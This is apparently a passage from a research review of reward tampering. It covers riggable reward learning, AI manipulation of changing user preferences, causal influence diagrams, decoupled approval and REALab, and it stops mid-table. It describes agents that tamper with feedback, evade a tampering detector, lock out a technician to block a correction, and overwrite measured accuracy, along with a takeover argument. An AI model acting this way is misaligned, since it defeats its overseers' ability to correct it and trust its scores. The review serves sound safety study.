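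| Policy | Under the true rewards | If every state is worth 1 | What the robot learns | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve throughout | 0.80 | 1.00 | the true rewards | 0.80 |
| Tamper at once | −0.04 | 0.95 | every state is worth 1 | 0.95 |

Serving is better than tampering in both columns that hold the standard fixed, but the robot still tampers. The learning process is riggable because the robot's choice between serving and tampering determines which of the two reward functions it learns. This version of the robot has no reward sensor, so it corrupts only the advisor's answer.

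### What the advisor would have said

If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward a person writes down and puts in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the note itself. If the note was written an hour ago, the agent can't change it, but the person can't add to it either. Armstrong and colleagues suggest a third instruction, which is to maximise the reward that the person *would have* written in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. Forging the note then doesn't help the agent, because a forged note isn't evidence of what the person would have written.

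This construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy π and define the reward in each environment by what the original process would have learned under π:

P(R | μ) = Σ over h of P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h)

If the service robot's default is to serve throughout, it uses the true rewards whatever it does. Tampering is then worth −0.04, and the robot serves.

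Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a 4×3 gridworld version of the career example. The father is one square west of the start and the mother two squares east. Money, worth 10 under the banker function, is one square north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor function, is one square south. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and an agent that has asked neither parent gives each function a weight of one half. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treats her answer as correct even if it never visits her. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits.

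| What the agents expect the parents to say | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent, by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother "banker", father "doctor" | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| all four combinations equally likely | asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
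| the same answer, either one equally likely | asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say but has to walk over and hear it before the answer counts. In the second, it knows that both parents will say "doctor" and avoids them, because half the banker's reward is worth more to it than all of the doctor's. In the third, it asks the father only because he is nearer.

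The counterfactual agent was bound to do well in this comparison because the experiment treats the answer it pursues as correct. It would do worse if the father's answer were correct. The standard agent's pointless questions and its refusal to ask are more informative results, because neither depends on which parent is right.

An uninfluenceable process can still be inaccurate. A robot that assumes from the start that every state is worth 1 has an uninfluenceable process, because its actions can't change that assumption. The accuracy of the counterfactual construction depends on its default policy. If that policy leads to Tampered, the advisor would have approved of everything, so the robot learns to treat everything as approved.

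The property also conflicts with designers' usual wish to let people modify the learning process while the agent runs. Armstrong and colleagues concede that such a process will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some "almost unriggable" compromise would be easier to specify. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) treats the counterfactual construction as one case of a more general method, in which designers mark part of the state as delicate and the agent ignores the influence it could have through that part. Everitt and Hutter's uninfluenceable reward modelling, a design rule for agents that learn a reward model, also meets Armstrong and colleagues' definition.

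### When the person changes

The service robot's designers know what they want, so they can dismiss whatever an advisor says in Tampered. A user who changes over the years is harder to dismiss. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant has meanwhile soothed her worries about her health because this makes her easier to satisfy, she may be sincerely content with the result, although her earlier self would be horrified.

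Their model, the *dynamic reward MDP*, adds a set of *cognitive states* θ to an ordinary MDP. A cognitive state covers whatever affects the person's judgement, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The agent's action can change it:

P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can evaluate any step, even one on which the person would be in a different cognitive state. It can therefore represent Alice's current opinion of what she may want next year.

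In one of their examples, a system can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob in his natural state gives 10 for a step on which the system leaves him alone and −100 for a step on which it shows him the material. As a believer, he gives −100 and 100. Over ten steps, the totals are:

| Policy | By natural Bob | By Bob the believer | By Bob as he is at each step |
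|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always show conspiracies | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

No policy is best according to both versions of Bob, a situation Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur converts him whenever the run is longer than two steps, because his approval after conversion soon outweighs the initial loss of 100.

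Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a policy with *inaction*, a policy under which the system does nothing. A policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the person's possible sequences of cognitive states relative to inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person. This definition includes influence that is a side effect, as well as influence that the system gains from.

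### Eight objectives

In an ambiguous case, a designer has to decide whose judgement counts at each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding. The table adds two examples to Bob's. In one, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one, and the assistant can motivate him or leave him alone. In the other, a recommender can show a user news, which counts as inaction, or clickbait, which the user likes at first but which leads them to distrust later recommendations.

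| Objective | Who judges each step | Bob | Derek | Clickbait or news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | the person at that step | convert | leave alone | news, then clickbait on the last step |
| Final | the person at the end | convert | motivate until the last step | news |
| Initial | the person at the start | leave alone | motivate | clickbait |
| Natural shifts | the person as they would be at that step under inaction | leave alone | motivate | clickbait |
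| Constrained real-time | the person at that step, with influence forbidden | leave alone | leave alone | news |
| Myopic | the person at that step, with no planning ahead | leave alone | motivate | clickbait |
| Privileged | one cognitive state chosen by the designers | depends on the choice | depends on the choice | depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | every reachable cognitive state, compared with inaction | leave alone | leave alone | news |

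Several of these objectives correspond roughly to the envelopes. The final objective is the note someone will write in an hour, the initial objective is the note from an hour ago, and the natural shifts objective resembles the note someone would have written without the agent.

The real-time and final objectives are too permissive because they reward the system for making the person's standards more generous. Carroll and colleagues see versions of both in current systems. A recommender trained to get clicks over time treats each click as the user's judgment at that moment. When language models are trained on human feedback, people usually compare complete answers after reading them, which resembles final reward and may explain why models flatter.

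Designers who learn a reward model and then train an agent on it may in effect be using the initial objective, which judges outcomes by the person's initial preferences. The agent then gains nothing by changing the standard, but Derek's case shows that this isn't enough. His initial self wants him to be a poet, so the assistant pushes him into a life that he then rates at −10 per step. The assistant's reward function is uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, but the assistant still changes Derek as a side effect of giving him what he once wanted. The initial objective can also lock a person into earlier preferences. If Bob is a believer when the system learns his preferences and he later drifts away from his beliefs, the system converts him back.

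Natural shifts avoids part of this by letting the standard develop as it would have without the system, but it gives the system no incentive to help anyone develop a better one. It also shares Derek's problem. The myopic objective, which some recommenders follow, prevents influence that takes several steps to increase reward, but clickbait increases reward immediately. A longer horizon deals with clickbait but can make slower kinds of influence worthwhile, such as encouraging addiction. The privileged objective works if the designers pick the right cognitive state, but how to pick it is the question they started with.

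The constrained and ParetoUD objectives tend to forbid too much. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (the UD in the name) if every reachable R_θ rates it at least as high as inaction. From these policies, ParetoUD selects one that none of the others improves on for one cognitive state without doing worse for another. In Bob's case, natural Bob dislikes every departure from inaction, so the system does nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no unambiguously good action exists, people should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

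The service robot's advisor also fits the model. It has one cognitive state before tampering and another after, and idling counts as inaction. The battery cost no longer matters. If the altered advisor values every state at 1, serving is optimal according to both cognitive states, so the case isn't ambiguous. The robot still tampers under the real-time and final objectives, but it serves under the initial, natural-shifts, constrained and ParetoUD objectives.

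ParetoUD does worse if the altered advisor values Tampered at 1 and the other states as before. Over 100 steps, idling averages 0.206 by either standard. A robot that spends 26 steps in Served and 74 in Tampered averages 0.208 by the original standard and 0.948 by the altered one. This policy scores higher than idling by both standards, and no other policy does better by one without doing worse by the other, so ParetoUD allows it. ParetoUD guarantees only that nobody is worse off than under the baseline, and idling throughout is a poor baseline.

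### Same mathematics, opposite verdicts

Carroll and colleagues' strongest argument against a general formula uses the example of an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. If the trainer nudges her to work out, she becomes energised and is glad of the nudges, even those she would resent when tired. The reward values and transitions are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but an objective that depends only on the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike.

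Carroll and colleagues partly accept the objection that their model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, but they doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant and put it into the reward functions. In their model, R_θ is whatever the best available reward-learning method would infer from the person at that time, and such methods mix preferences with mistakes and passing moods. They also doubt that a person has a single true underlying reward function. If one exists, nobody has a workable way to find it.

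According to Carroll and colleagues, a defender of the real-time objective can't justify converting Bob just by pointing to how much happier believing makes him, because adding up the scores assumes that 100 means the same to both Bobs, which philosophers dispute. If the conversion seems wrong, the defender could say that natural Bob's −100 must be too small. But making that score more negative until it prevents the conversion doesn't help, because the believer could raise his own score in response, and so on without end.

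Including θ in the state and using one reward function for everything also does not help, because it either amounts to the real-time objective or leaves open whose judgement to use. Once the designers have chosen an objective, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP, but the reduction does not help them choose the objective.

### Is a changed preference corruption?

Those who see corruption can point out that the influence produced the later self's approval, so that approval can't justify the influence. The altered advisor in Tampered is an extreme case. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for systems that learn what each user wants, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of the user's preferences through long interaction. The system can then faithfully serve wishes that it has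 shaped.

People may not notice this influence as it happens. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants rated several options before and after talking to an AI agent that was either neutral or designed to steer them towards a harmful choice. They rated the neutral and manipulative agents similarly, so asking users whether they trust a system is weak protection against manipulation.

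On the opposing view, an assistant that treats every change in a person as damage will stop people from learning. Changing the person is the purpose of tutoring and therapy. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user, Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages these patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

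Kanwal and Tran (2026) take this view furthest in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that there is no untouched set of preferences to protect, because people form preferences partly by interacting with tools, institutions and one another. Even measuring preferences affects them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the probabilities are identical. Schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, and most people accept much of this. Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern how systems influence preferences over time, since no system that structures an interaction is neutral.

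In the manipulation experiment, even among participants who talked to the neutral agent, only 16.7% left their rating of the best option unchanged in one type of decision, and 37.6% in another. Some of the changes may be noise, since people don't always give the same rating twice. Still, the result suggests that a system that talks to people has no obvious equivalent of inaction. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and say that designers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

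Influencing people's answers can make a learned reward more accurate. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed the question people answered when comparing pieces of behaviour, so that their answers better fitted the model that the learning algorithm assumes. Asking about the change in expected return led to near-optimal performance more often than the control question did, while asking about regret helped only with larger datasets. The researchers could tell improvement from damage because the task had a known reward, which nobody has in Alice's case.

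One approach is to judge how a preference changed instead of comparing the old preference with the new one. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws the usual distinction between persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person can consciously weigh, and manipulation, which often works covertly or exploits weaknesses in how people judge. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) uses a more precise test, the *indifference criterion*. An influence is manipulative if it is meant to be effective but wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the other person.

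This criterion can separate cases that look identical in a dynamic reward MDP because it uses information that the MDP doesn't contain. It would rule out the system that converts Bob if that system selects material only for its effect, but it would also rule out Diana's trainer if the trainer picks whichever nudge gets her off the couch, however grateful she is later. It doesn't cover purely accidental influence, such as an assistant making Derek miserable as a by-product of serving his ambition.

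The same question arises over how a learning algorithm should treat old feedback. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people's moral judgements over time and argues that some shifts may be authentic changes of mind. An algorithm should give later answers more weight if the person has thought the matter through, but use a method that is robust to noise if the answers merely fluctuate. The data can show that the answers changed, but choosing between these methods requires knowing why.

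Kanwal and Tran want changes in people's values to be coherent, grounded in good evidence, protected from manipulation, empowering and endorsed on reflection. Requiring good evidence helps with Bob, whose new beliefs are presumably false, but less with Alice, who may know all the facts about fast food and simply care less than she did. If she now endorses the change on reflection but her earlier self would have rejected it on reflection, someone still has to decide which reflection counts.

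## Incentives to tamper, read from causal diagrams

Carroll and colleagues find incentives for influence by working out the optimal policies of a particular MDP. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised 2021), start instead from a diagram of what can affect what, and can sometimes rule out an incentive before anyone has specified a probability or a reward. They study *reward tampering*, which means raising the observed reward by changing the process that produces it. The boat that circled the lagoon didn't tamper, because it exploited a badly chosen score without changing the scoring program. A corrupt reward MDP doesn't distinguish tampering from this kind of exploitation.

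### How to read the diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or diamond means one quantity can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

Suppose a program computes the service robot's reward. Let A₁ be the robot's first action, S₂ the state that follows, Θ₂ the program's settings at that point and R₂ the reward it returns. If the robot can get at the program, its action can affect its reward by two routes:

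- A₁ → S₂ → R₂
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The designers want the robot to take the first route, which is to serve. The observed reward at step t is R(S_t; Θ_t), while the true reward is R(S_t; Θ*), where Θ* stands for the settings the designers intend.

An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring about an event if it can do so and the event would raise its observed reward. It can have such a goal for a quantity X only if X lies on a directed path from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves a converse for diagrams with one decision. If such a path exists, at least one model with the diagram's arrows gives the agent an incentive to control X. The proof uses a model in which every quantity on the path copies the one before it and everything else is 0. The reward then equals the decision, which is 0 or 1. If X were stuck at the value it has when the decision is 0,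 the agent would get a reward of 0 instead of 1.

Another model with the same arrows may contain no incentive. If the program already returns 1 in every state, the robot gains nothing by editing it, even though the diagram still contains the path. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot show that one exists.

If every path from X to a reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence X is to make it more informative about something else.

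According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), earlier work had to supplement ordinary causal graphs with separate theorems because the graphs don't contain enough information to show incentives. An incentive also differs from an intention, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties to an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. An incentive depends on whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable, so a robot could have an incentive to tamper but be too limited to discover it.

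### Three ways to reach Tampered

The running example doesn't specify what the robot does to get into Tampered. At least three stories fit.

| What the robot does | Path from action to reward |
|---|---|
| It rewrites the scoring program to return 1 everywhere | action → program → reward |
| It wears down the advisor, whose answers train the scoring program | action → advisor's answers → program → reward |
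| It tapes a picture of a perfectly served room over the camera | action → camera's view → reading → reward |

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, distinguishes wireheading, feedback tampering and input tampering. Everitt and colleagues count the first two as one kind, since both end in a changed reward function. Their example of wireheading is partly real. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves in the game, and a capable agent could use it to set the score. A self-driving car would be tampering with an input if it made its GPS receiver report arrival and then stopped driving.

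An ordinary MDP doesn't represent any of this. Someone has to decide which part of the world counts as the reward function and which conditions it relies on, for example that the robot won't edit the program or dodge the person who updates it. Tampering means breaking those conditions. This decision also matters in practice, because a remedy that prevents one kind of tampering may not prevent the others.

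### Judging the future by today's reward function

A standard agent at step k adds up the rewards it will receive, each computed by whatever program is running at the time. In *current-reward-function optimisation*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for programs able to rewrite their own code, the agent scores all future states with the program it has now:

standard: Σ over t of R(S_t; Θ_t)

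current function: Σ over t of R(S_t; Θ_k)

Suppose the robot's program initially gives the true reward in every state. Rewriting the program would produce readings of 1 later, but the current program scores those later states at 0. Tampering is therefore worth 0.008, the same as its value in true reward, so the robot serves.

This works less smoothly if the designers still have to correct the program. The correction changes the agent's goal, and the agent can either take that change into account when it plans or ignore it.

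Suppose the robot's program has the values of Served and Idle swapped, and a technician will fix it after 10 steps of a 100-step run. The robot can prevent the fix by locking the maintenance panel, which takes one step and earns no reward.

| Plan | Estimate if the robot considers the change | Estimate if it ignores the change | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the panel open | 26 | 80 | 74 |
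| Lock the panel | 79.2 | 79.2 | 19.8 |

A robot that considers the change foresees 90 steps of serving, which its present program scores at only 0.2 each, so it locks the panel. In the diagram, this incentive follows the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, because the program determines what the robot will do next. A robot that ignores the change plans as if it would go on idling for all 100 steps, so locking the panel would only waste a step. It leaves the panel unlocked, and after the technician arrives, it serves.

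Everitt and colleagues show the same contrast in a gridworld where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and stepping on either of two other tiles flips the value of rocks or diamonds. An optimal standard agent makes both valuable and collects everything. The agent that considers future changes to its reward function avoids the user and collects rocks. The agent that ignores those changes meets the user on its way, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

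The last agent is indifferent to correction. If the user stood a few tiles off its route, it would have no reason to detour to the user and would push rocks. Nor would it have reason to protect a good reward function from an accident, whereas an agent that considers changes to its reward function would. Everitt and colleagues therefore base the choice between the two on whether the designers have more need of protection from accidents or freedom to make corrections.

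The results for both designs rest on assumptions that correspond to arrows missing from the causal diagrams. Both designs need the reward function to be *private*, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read it, the agent may gain by rewriting it to look cooperative. Both also need the current reward function to score only states, not the settings of later reward functions. The agent that considers changes to its reward function needs the further assumption that reward functions carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, it might change its reward function to see how the user reacts.

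Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning naturally ignores such changes, while some variants of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes, consider them. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* observes that some standard agents ignore the possibility of having their actions overridden, which leaves people free to correct them.

### Learning the goal without steering it

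An agent that ignores future corrections can't prepare for them. With an uninfluenceable learning process, as Armstrong and colleagues define it, the agent can plan for what it will learn but can't choose the result. Everitt and colleagues consider two ways to build such a process.

In *direct learning*, the agent maximises the true reward function, which it never sees, and treats the advisor's answers as evidence about it. No arrow leads from the agent's actions to the true reward function, so the agent can't tamper with it. The agent may still have a reason to influence the answers, but under assumptions like those above, only to make them more informative.

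The weak point is the agent's model of how answers depend on the truth. Designers have to supply this model because the agent never observes the true reward and so can't check the model itself. Suppose *serve* and *idle* again lead out of Tampered, and the robot assigns probability 0.1 to Tampered being truly worth 1 and 0.9 to it being worth 0. The robot can spend one step of a 100-step run in Tampered to ask the advisor.

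| What the robot assumes about answers in Tampered | Serve throughout | Visit once, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| the advisor tells the truth | 80 | 81.3 |
| the advisor approves whatever the truth is | 80 | 79.3 |

Under the first assumption, the robot goes to Tampered to find out how good it is, is told that it is wonderful, and stays there for the rest of the run, earning a true reward of 0. It had no incentive to corrupt the advisor, but went there for information and misjudged how reliable the advice would be. Under the second assumption, it stays away, but the designers already had to know that advice from Tampered is worthless, which is much the same knowledge as Kosoy's marking of corrupt states. Even with a correct model, seeking more information can be harmful. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcibly interrogates its user.

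The other way is Armstrong's counterfactual construction, in which the agent pursues the reward function it would have ended up with under a fixed safe policy. This construction doesn't require a description of how a tampered advisor answers, but the process that turns people's reactions into a reward function must be learnable and must work the same way in the actual and counterfactual cases.

Both kinds of agent may disregard a genuine correction. The direct learner may do so because it judges the correction uninformative, and the counterfactual agent because nobody would have made that correction under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues propose making the agent ignore possible changes to the learning process itself. The agent then has no reason to stop the designers from replacing that process if it goes wrong.

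### When the inputs are false

None of these designs deals with the picture over the camera. The scoring program is correct both before and after the picture is put up, so judging by the current program doesn't help. The program still gives a reading of 1 because the picture looks like a perfectly served room.

If the robot steers by the same camera that the reward program uses, it has some reason not to tamper with the camera, because it would serve badly if it couldn't see. That reason disappears if the reward program has its own camera, and it is weak in Tampered, where every action leads back to the same state.

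Everitt and colleagues prove that if some fixed rule of behaviour reliably does the task, a reward function based on the whole history of actions and observations can solve the problem by giving reward only as long as the agent has followed that rule. They admit that this is useless in practice, because anyone who could write down the rule could program it directly.

Bill Hibbard (2012) proposed a more promising idea, which is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. The robot knows that it put up the picture, so its predictions of the future include an unserved room behind it. A reward function applied to those predictions gives 0.

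The reward function then has to decode the agent's beliefs correctly. An agent might record 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and after retraining record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still uses the old encoding would reward the opposite behaviour. As before, an agent can either consider or ignore changes, this time to the model that produces its beliefs, and only an agent that ignores them has no reason to interfere with that model.

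The running example is also harder than Everitt and colleagues' test case, where the agent can clear its vision again. In Tampered, the picture never comes off the camera, so an agent trained only to predict what its camera will show has no need to keep track of the room behind the picture. The designers could respond by giving reward only when the agent's beliefs clearly indicate good service, so that an agent that doesn't know the state of the room gets no reward.

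### Decoupled approval

Everitt and colleagues derive how ideal agents would behave and leave it to others to turn their principles into scalable algorithms. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) instead start with two standard learning algorithms and make a small change to each.

The agent learns from *approval*, a score δ(s, k) for taking action k in state s. The supervisor is supposed to consider long-term consequences when scoring, so the agent can choose the action with the highest score without looking further ahead.

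At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out the first, a, and asks the supervisor about the second, k. The score comes back after a has had its effect, so a may have corrupted it. The agent then adjusts the parameters θ of its policy π by

θ ← θ + α · (observed score for k) · ∇ log π(k | s)

where α is a small step size and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which k becomes more likely. This is the usual policy-gradient rule except that it reinforces the action the agent asked about, instead of the one it took.

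Suppose that corruption adds some amount c to the score, which may depend on the state the agent has reached but not on the question. The average update is then

E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The second term splits into two factors because k is independent of a, and hence of c. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so increases in some must be offset by decreases in others. This leaves the update the agent would make with uncorrupted scores.

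As an illustration, let the robot in Served pick each action with probability 1/3, and let tampering add 1 to whatever score comes next.

| Action in question | True approval | Average score, asking about the action taken | Average score, asking about an independent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| serve | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.13 |
| idle | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| tamper | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

When the questions are independent, every score rises by a third of a point, and serving still scores highest. The advisor in the running example instead gives 1 to everything, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The averages are then 0.87, 0.47 and 0.33, so the differences shrink by a third but the order stays the same.

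Corruption that favours particular answers is more dangerous. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandising* if it raises the score specifically for questions about itself. Suppose tampering adds 10 to the score for tampering and nothing to the scores for other actions. If the robot tampers with probability p, questions about tampering score 10p on average, which exceeds the 0.8 for serving once p is above 0.08. Uesato and colleagues suspect their method still works if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such an action at each step, but they have not proved it.

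The method also doesn't address traps. A robot that starts with equal probabilities enters Tampered after three steps on average, before it has learned much. Some other mechanism has to keep the robot out of Tampered or return it to Served.

Even if each question is independent of the action taken at that step, questions and actions can still be correlated over the whole of training. Uesato and colleagues found a case with two actions where this led the Q-learning version to learn to tamper. The policy drifts during training, and when it favours tampering, both the action and the question are more likely to be *tamper*. Questions about tampering therefore coincide with inflated scores. Making each update larger when the question was less probable corrects for this. With this correction, 98 of 100 runs favoured the right action more than 80% of the time, compared with 15 without it and none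 for ordinary approval learning. Both versions of the algorithm receive the same feedback, so an analysis that starts from an agent's objective, as causal influence diagrams do, would not distinguish them.

### Experiments with movable feedback

In most simulated environments, the agent can't tamper with the channel that delivers its reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes that protected channel. The platform is a 3D world where an agent collects apples and gets feedback only from *registers*, which are physical objects in the same world. The main type is a pair of blocks, and the distance between them encodes a number. Pushing one block makes the next reading wrong, while pushing the other makes all later readings wrong.

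Uesato and colleagues ran their main test there. Small apples are worth 1, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. They counted an episode as tampering if the register was ever off by more than 10. The approval scores came from a network that was trained beforehand on the true rewards and was not designed to penalise tampering. Most agents trained for about 100 million steps, and the results are averages over two runs.

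| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

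The standard agent goes straight for the blocks and ignores the apples. The last row gives the rate of accidental knocks, and the decoupled policy-gradient agent matches it. Most of the improvement comes from not planning ahead, since ordinary approval alone cuts tampering from 78% to 18%. The ordinary-approval agent collects apples until it happens to pass a register, then picks it up and carries it along. On a second task, where the approval network did penalise tampering, every approval agent tampered in only 1–3% of episodes, and decoupling made no visible difference.

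The detector caught every case of tampering by a standard agent that it had not seen before. But an agent trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks and shift each a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* proposes giving supervisors a view of the agent's internal computations, so that they can lower the reward if they notice a plan to deceive them. An agent trained against this monitoring might also learn to evade it.

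Kumar and colleagues consider an agent's failure in REALab more informative than its success, because the real world offers far more ways to tamper. REALab's block registers also leave out richer kinds of corruption, such as permanently raising the score for particular actions only. Uesato and colleagues say that REALab still violates their theorem's assumption about corruption, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the low tampering rates they found there. Their experiments also used a trained network in place of a human supervisor. A person would have to judge the long-term effects of actions that the agent never took, which Uesato and colleagues acknowledge may be hard.

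### Would a capable agent intervene anyway?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that reward is ambiguous evidence about a goal. If designers send a high reward whenever a room is well served, an agent may conclude that they care about the room or that they care about the reward being sent. No observation can refute the second conclusion, because the reward the agent observes is always the reward that arrived.

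The example of the robot that can leave Tampered shows how this could lead to tampering. Let p be the probability the robot gives to the hypothesis that its goal is a high number on the wire. This hypothesis and the alternative both fit everything it has seen in Served and Idle, but one visit to Tampered would distinguish them. The visit is worth making once p exceeds about 4% over 100 steps, or 0.04% over 10,000 steps. When the robot visits, the reading is 1, as the wire hypothesis predicted, so it stays. If Tampered has no exit, the robot would be stuck there even if the wire hypothesis were wrong, so p would have to exceed 80% for the visit to be worthwhile.

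The argument therefore holds only if the agent learns its goal from reward, plans far enough ahead to value an experiment, can run one without losing much, and doesn't start out almost certain that the wire hypothesis is false. The agent's available actions must also make the intervention possible, which they may not if it is confined to a few simple ones. People would presumably try to take back control of the reward, but Cohen and colleagues assume that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible.

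According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food. Cohen and Hutter write for The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner is probably incompatible with humanity's survival. This drastic conclusion goes well beyond the ambiguity in the data and depends heavily on the assumption that the agent would win the competition for resources.

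Current-reward-function optimisation avoids the ambiguity if a program can score imagined states, because the agent can consult it instead of guessing. If a person hands out the rewards, there is no such program, so the agent has to learn a reward function from past readings, and the wire hypothesis fits those readings perfectly. Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible solutions, including short-sightedness, imitation, quantilisation and risk aversion, and have concerns about each. Decoupled approval relies on short-sightedness, since its agent never runs an experiment for the sake of a later benefit, and Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent relies on risk aversion.

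Critics doubt that trained systems pursue reward at all. The notes for Hear This Idea's podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* include this question and a common analogy, that evolution selected people for reproduction without making it their aim. Training may likewise leave an agent with fixed aims of its own, and the agent might use reward only to learn how to achieve them. Defenders of the argument reply that if an agent keeps revising its idea of success to fit the reward it observes, and pursues that success, it is optimising reward whatever its deeper motive. This seems right for such an agent, but it doesn't show that training produces one.

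Another reply is that whether an agent discovers tampering depends on how it learns. An agent that improves by small steps from its own experience may never learn to tamper if its first attempts lower the reward. An agent that plans with a model of the world could work out the whole sequence of actions in advance. Kumar and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in REALab. When they placed the registers too far from the apples, the agents didn't explore enough to discover tampering, so the researchers had to move the registers closer.

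## What trained language models do to their own feedback

The agents in REALab could corrupt their feedback only by pushing blocks. A language model gets its feedback from users, test programs and other models, and it can affect all of them through the text and code it writes.

### Two failures under one name

Researchers call most unwanted ways of getting a high score *reward hacking*. The term covers both exploiting a badly specified reward and reward tampering.

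Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a case of bad specification at OpenAI. To give ChatGPT a "nerdy" persona, the company used a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT learned to mention them, and OpenAI then trained newer models on those answers. This wasn't tampering, because the reward model worked as OpenAI had built it.

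*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example of tampering by an agent that changes its own code. Most of the agent's edits are harmless, but two lines replace the measured accuracy with a fixed value of 1.0 before the program saves it.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between gaming a training signal and breaking the constraints that developers meant the environment to impose. But an agent can break a constraint without tampering. If it escapes its test environment and steals the answers, the scoring program still marks its answers correctly, but the mark no longer measures ability.

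A corrupt reward MDP represents the goblins, the false accuracy and the stolen answers in the same way. Causal diagrams can distinguish them once someone has decided what belongs to the reward process.

### Users who approve of harm

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would progress from flattery to tampering with their reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that this happened very rarely, after a carefully designed sequence of training tasks. Their own experiment used only ratings from users.

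The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, the model talked for one or two turns with users simulated by other language models. An algorithm then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

| Setting | What the model learned | Why users rewarded it |
|---|---|---|
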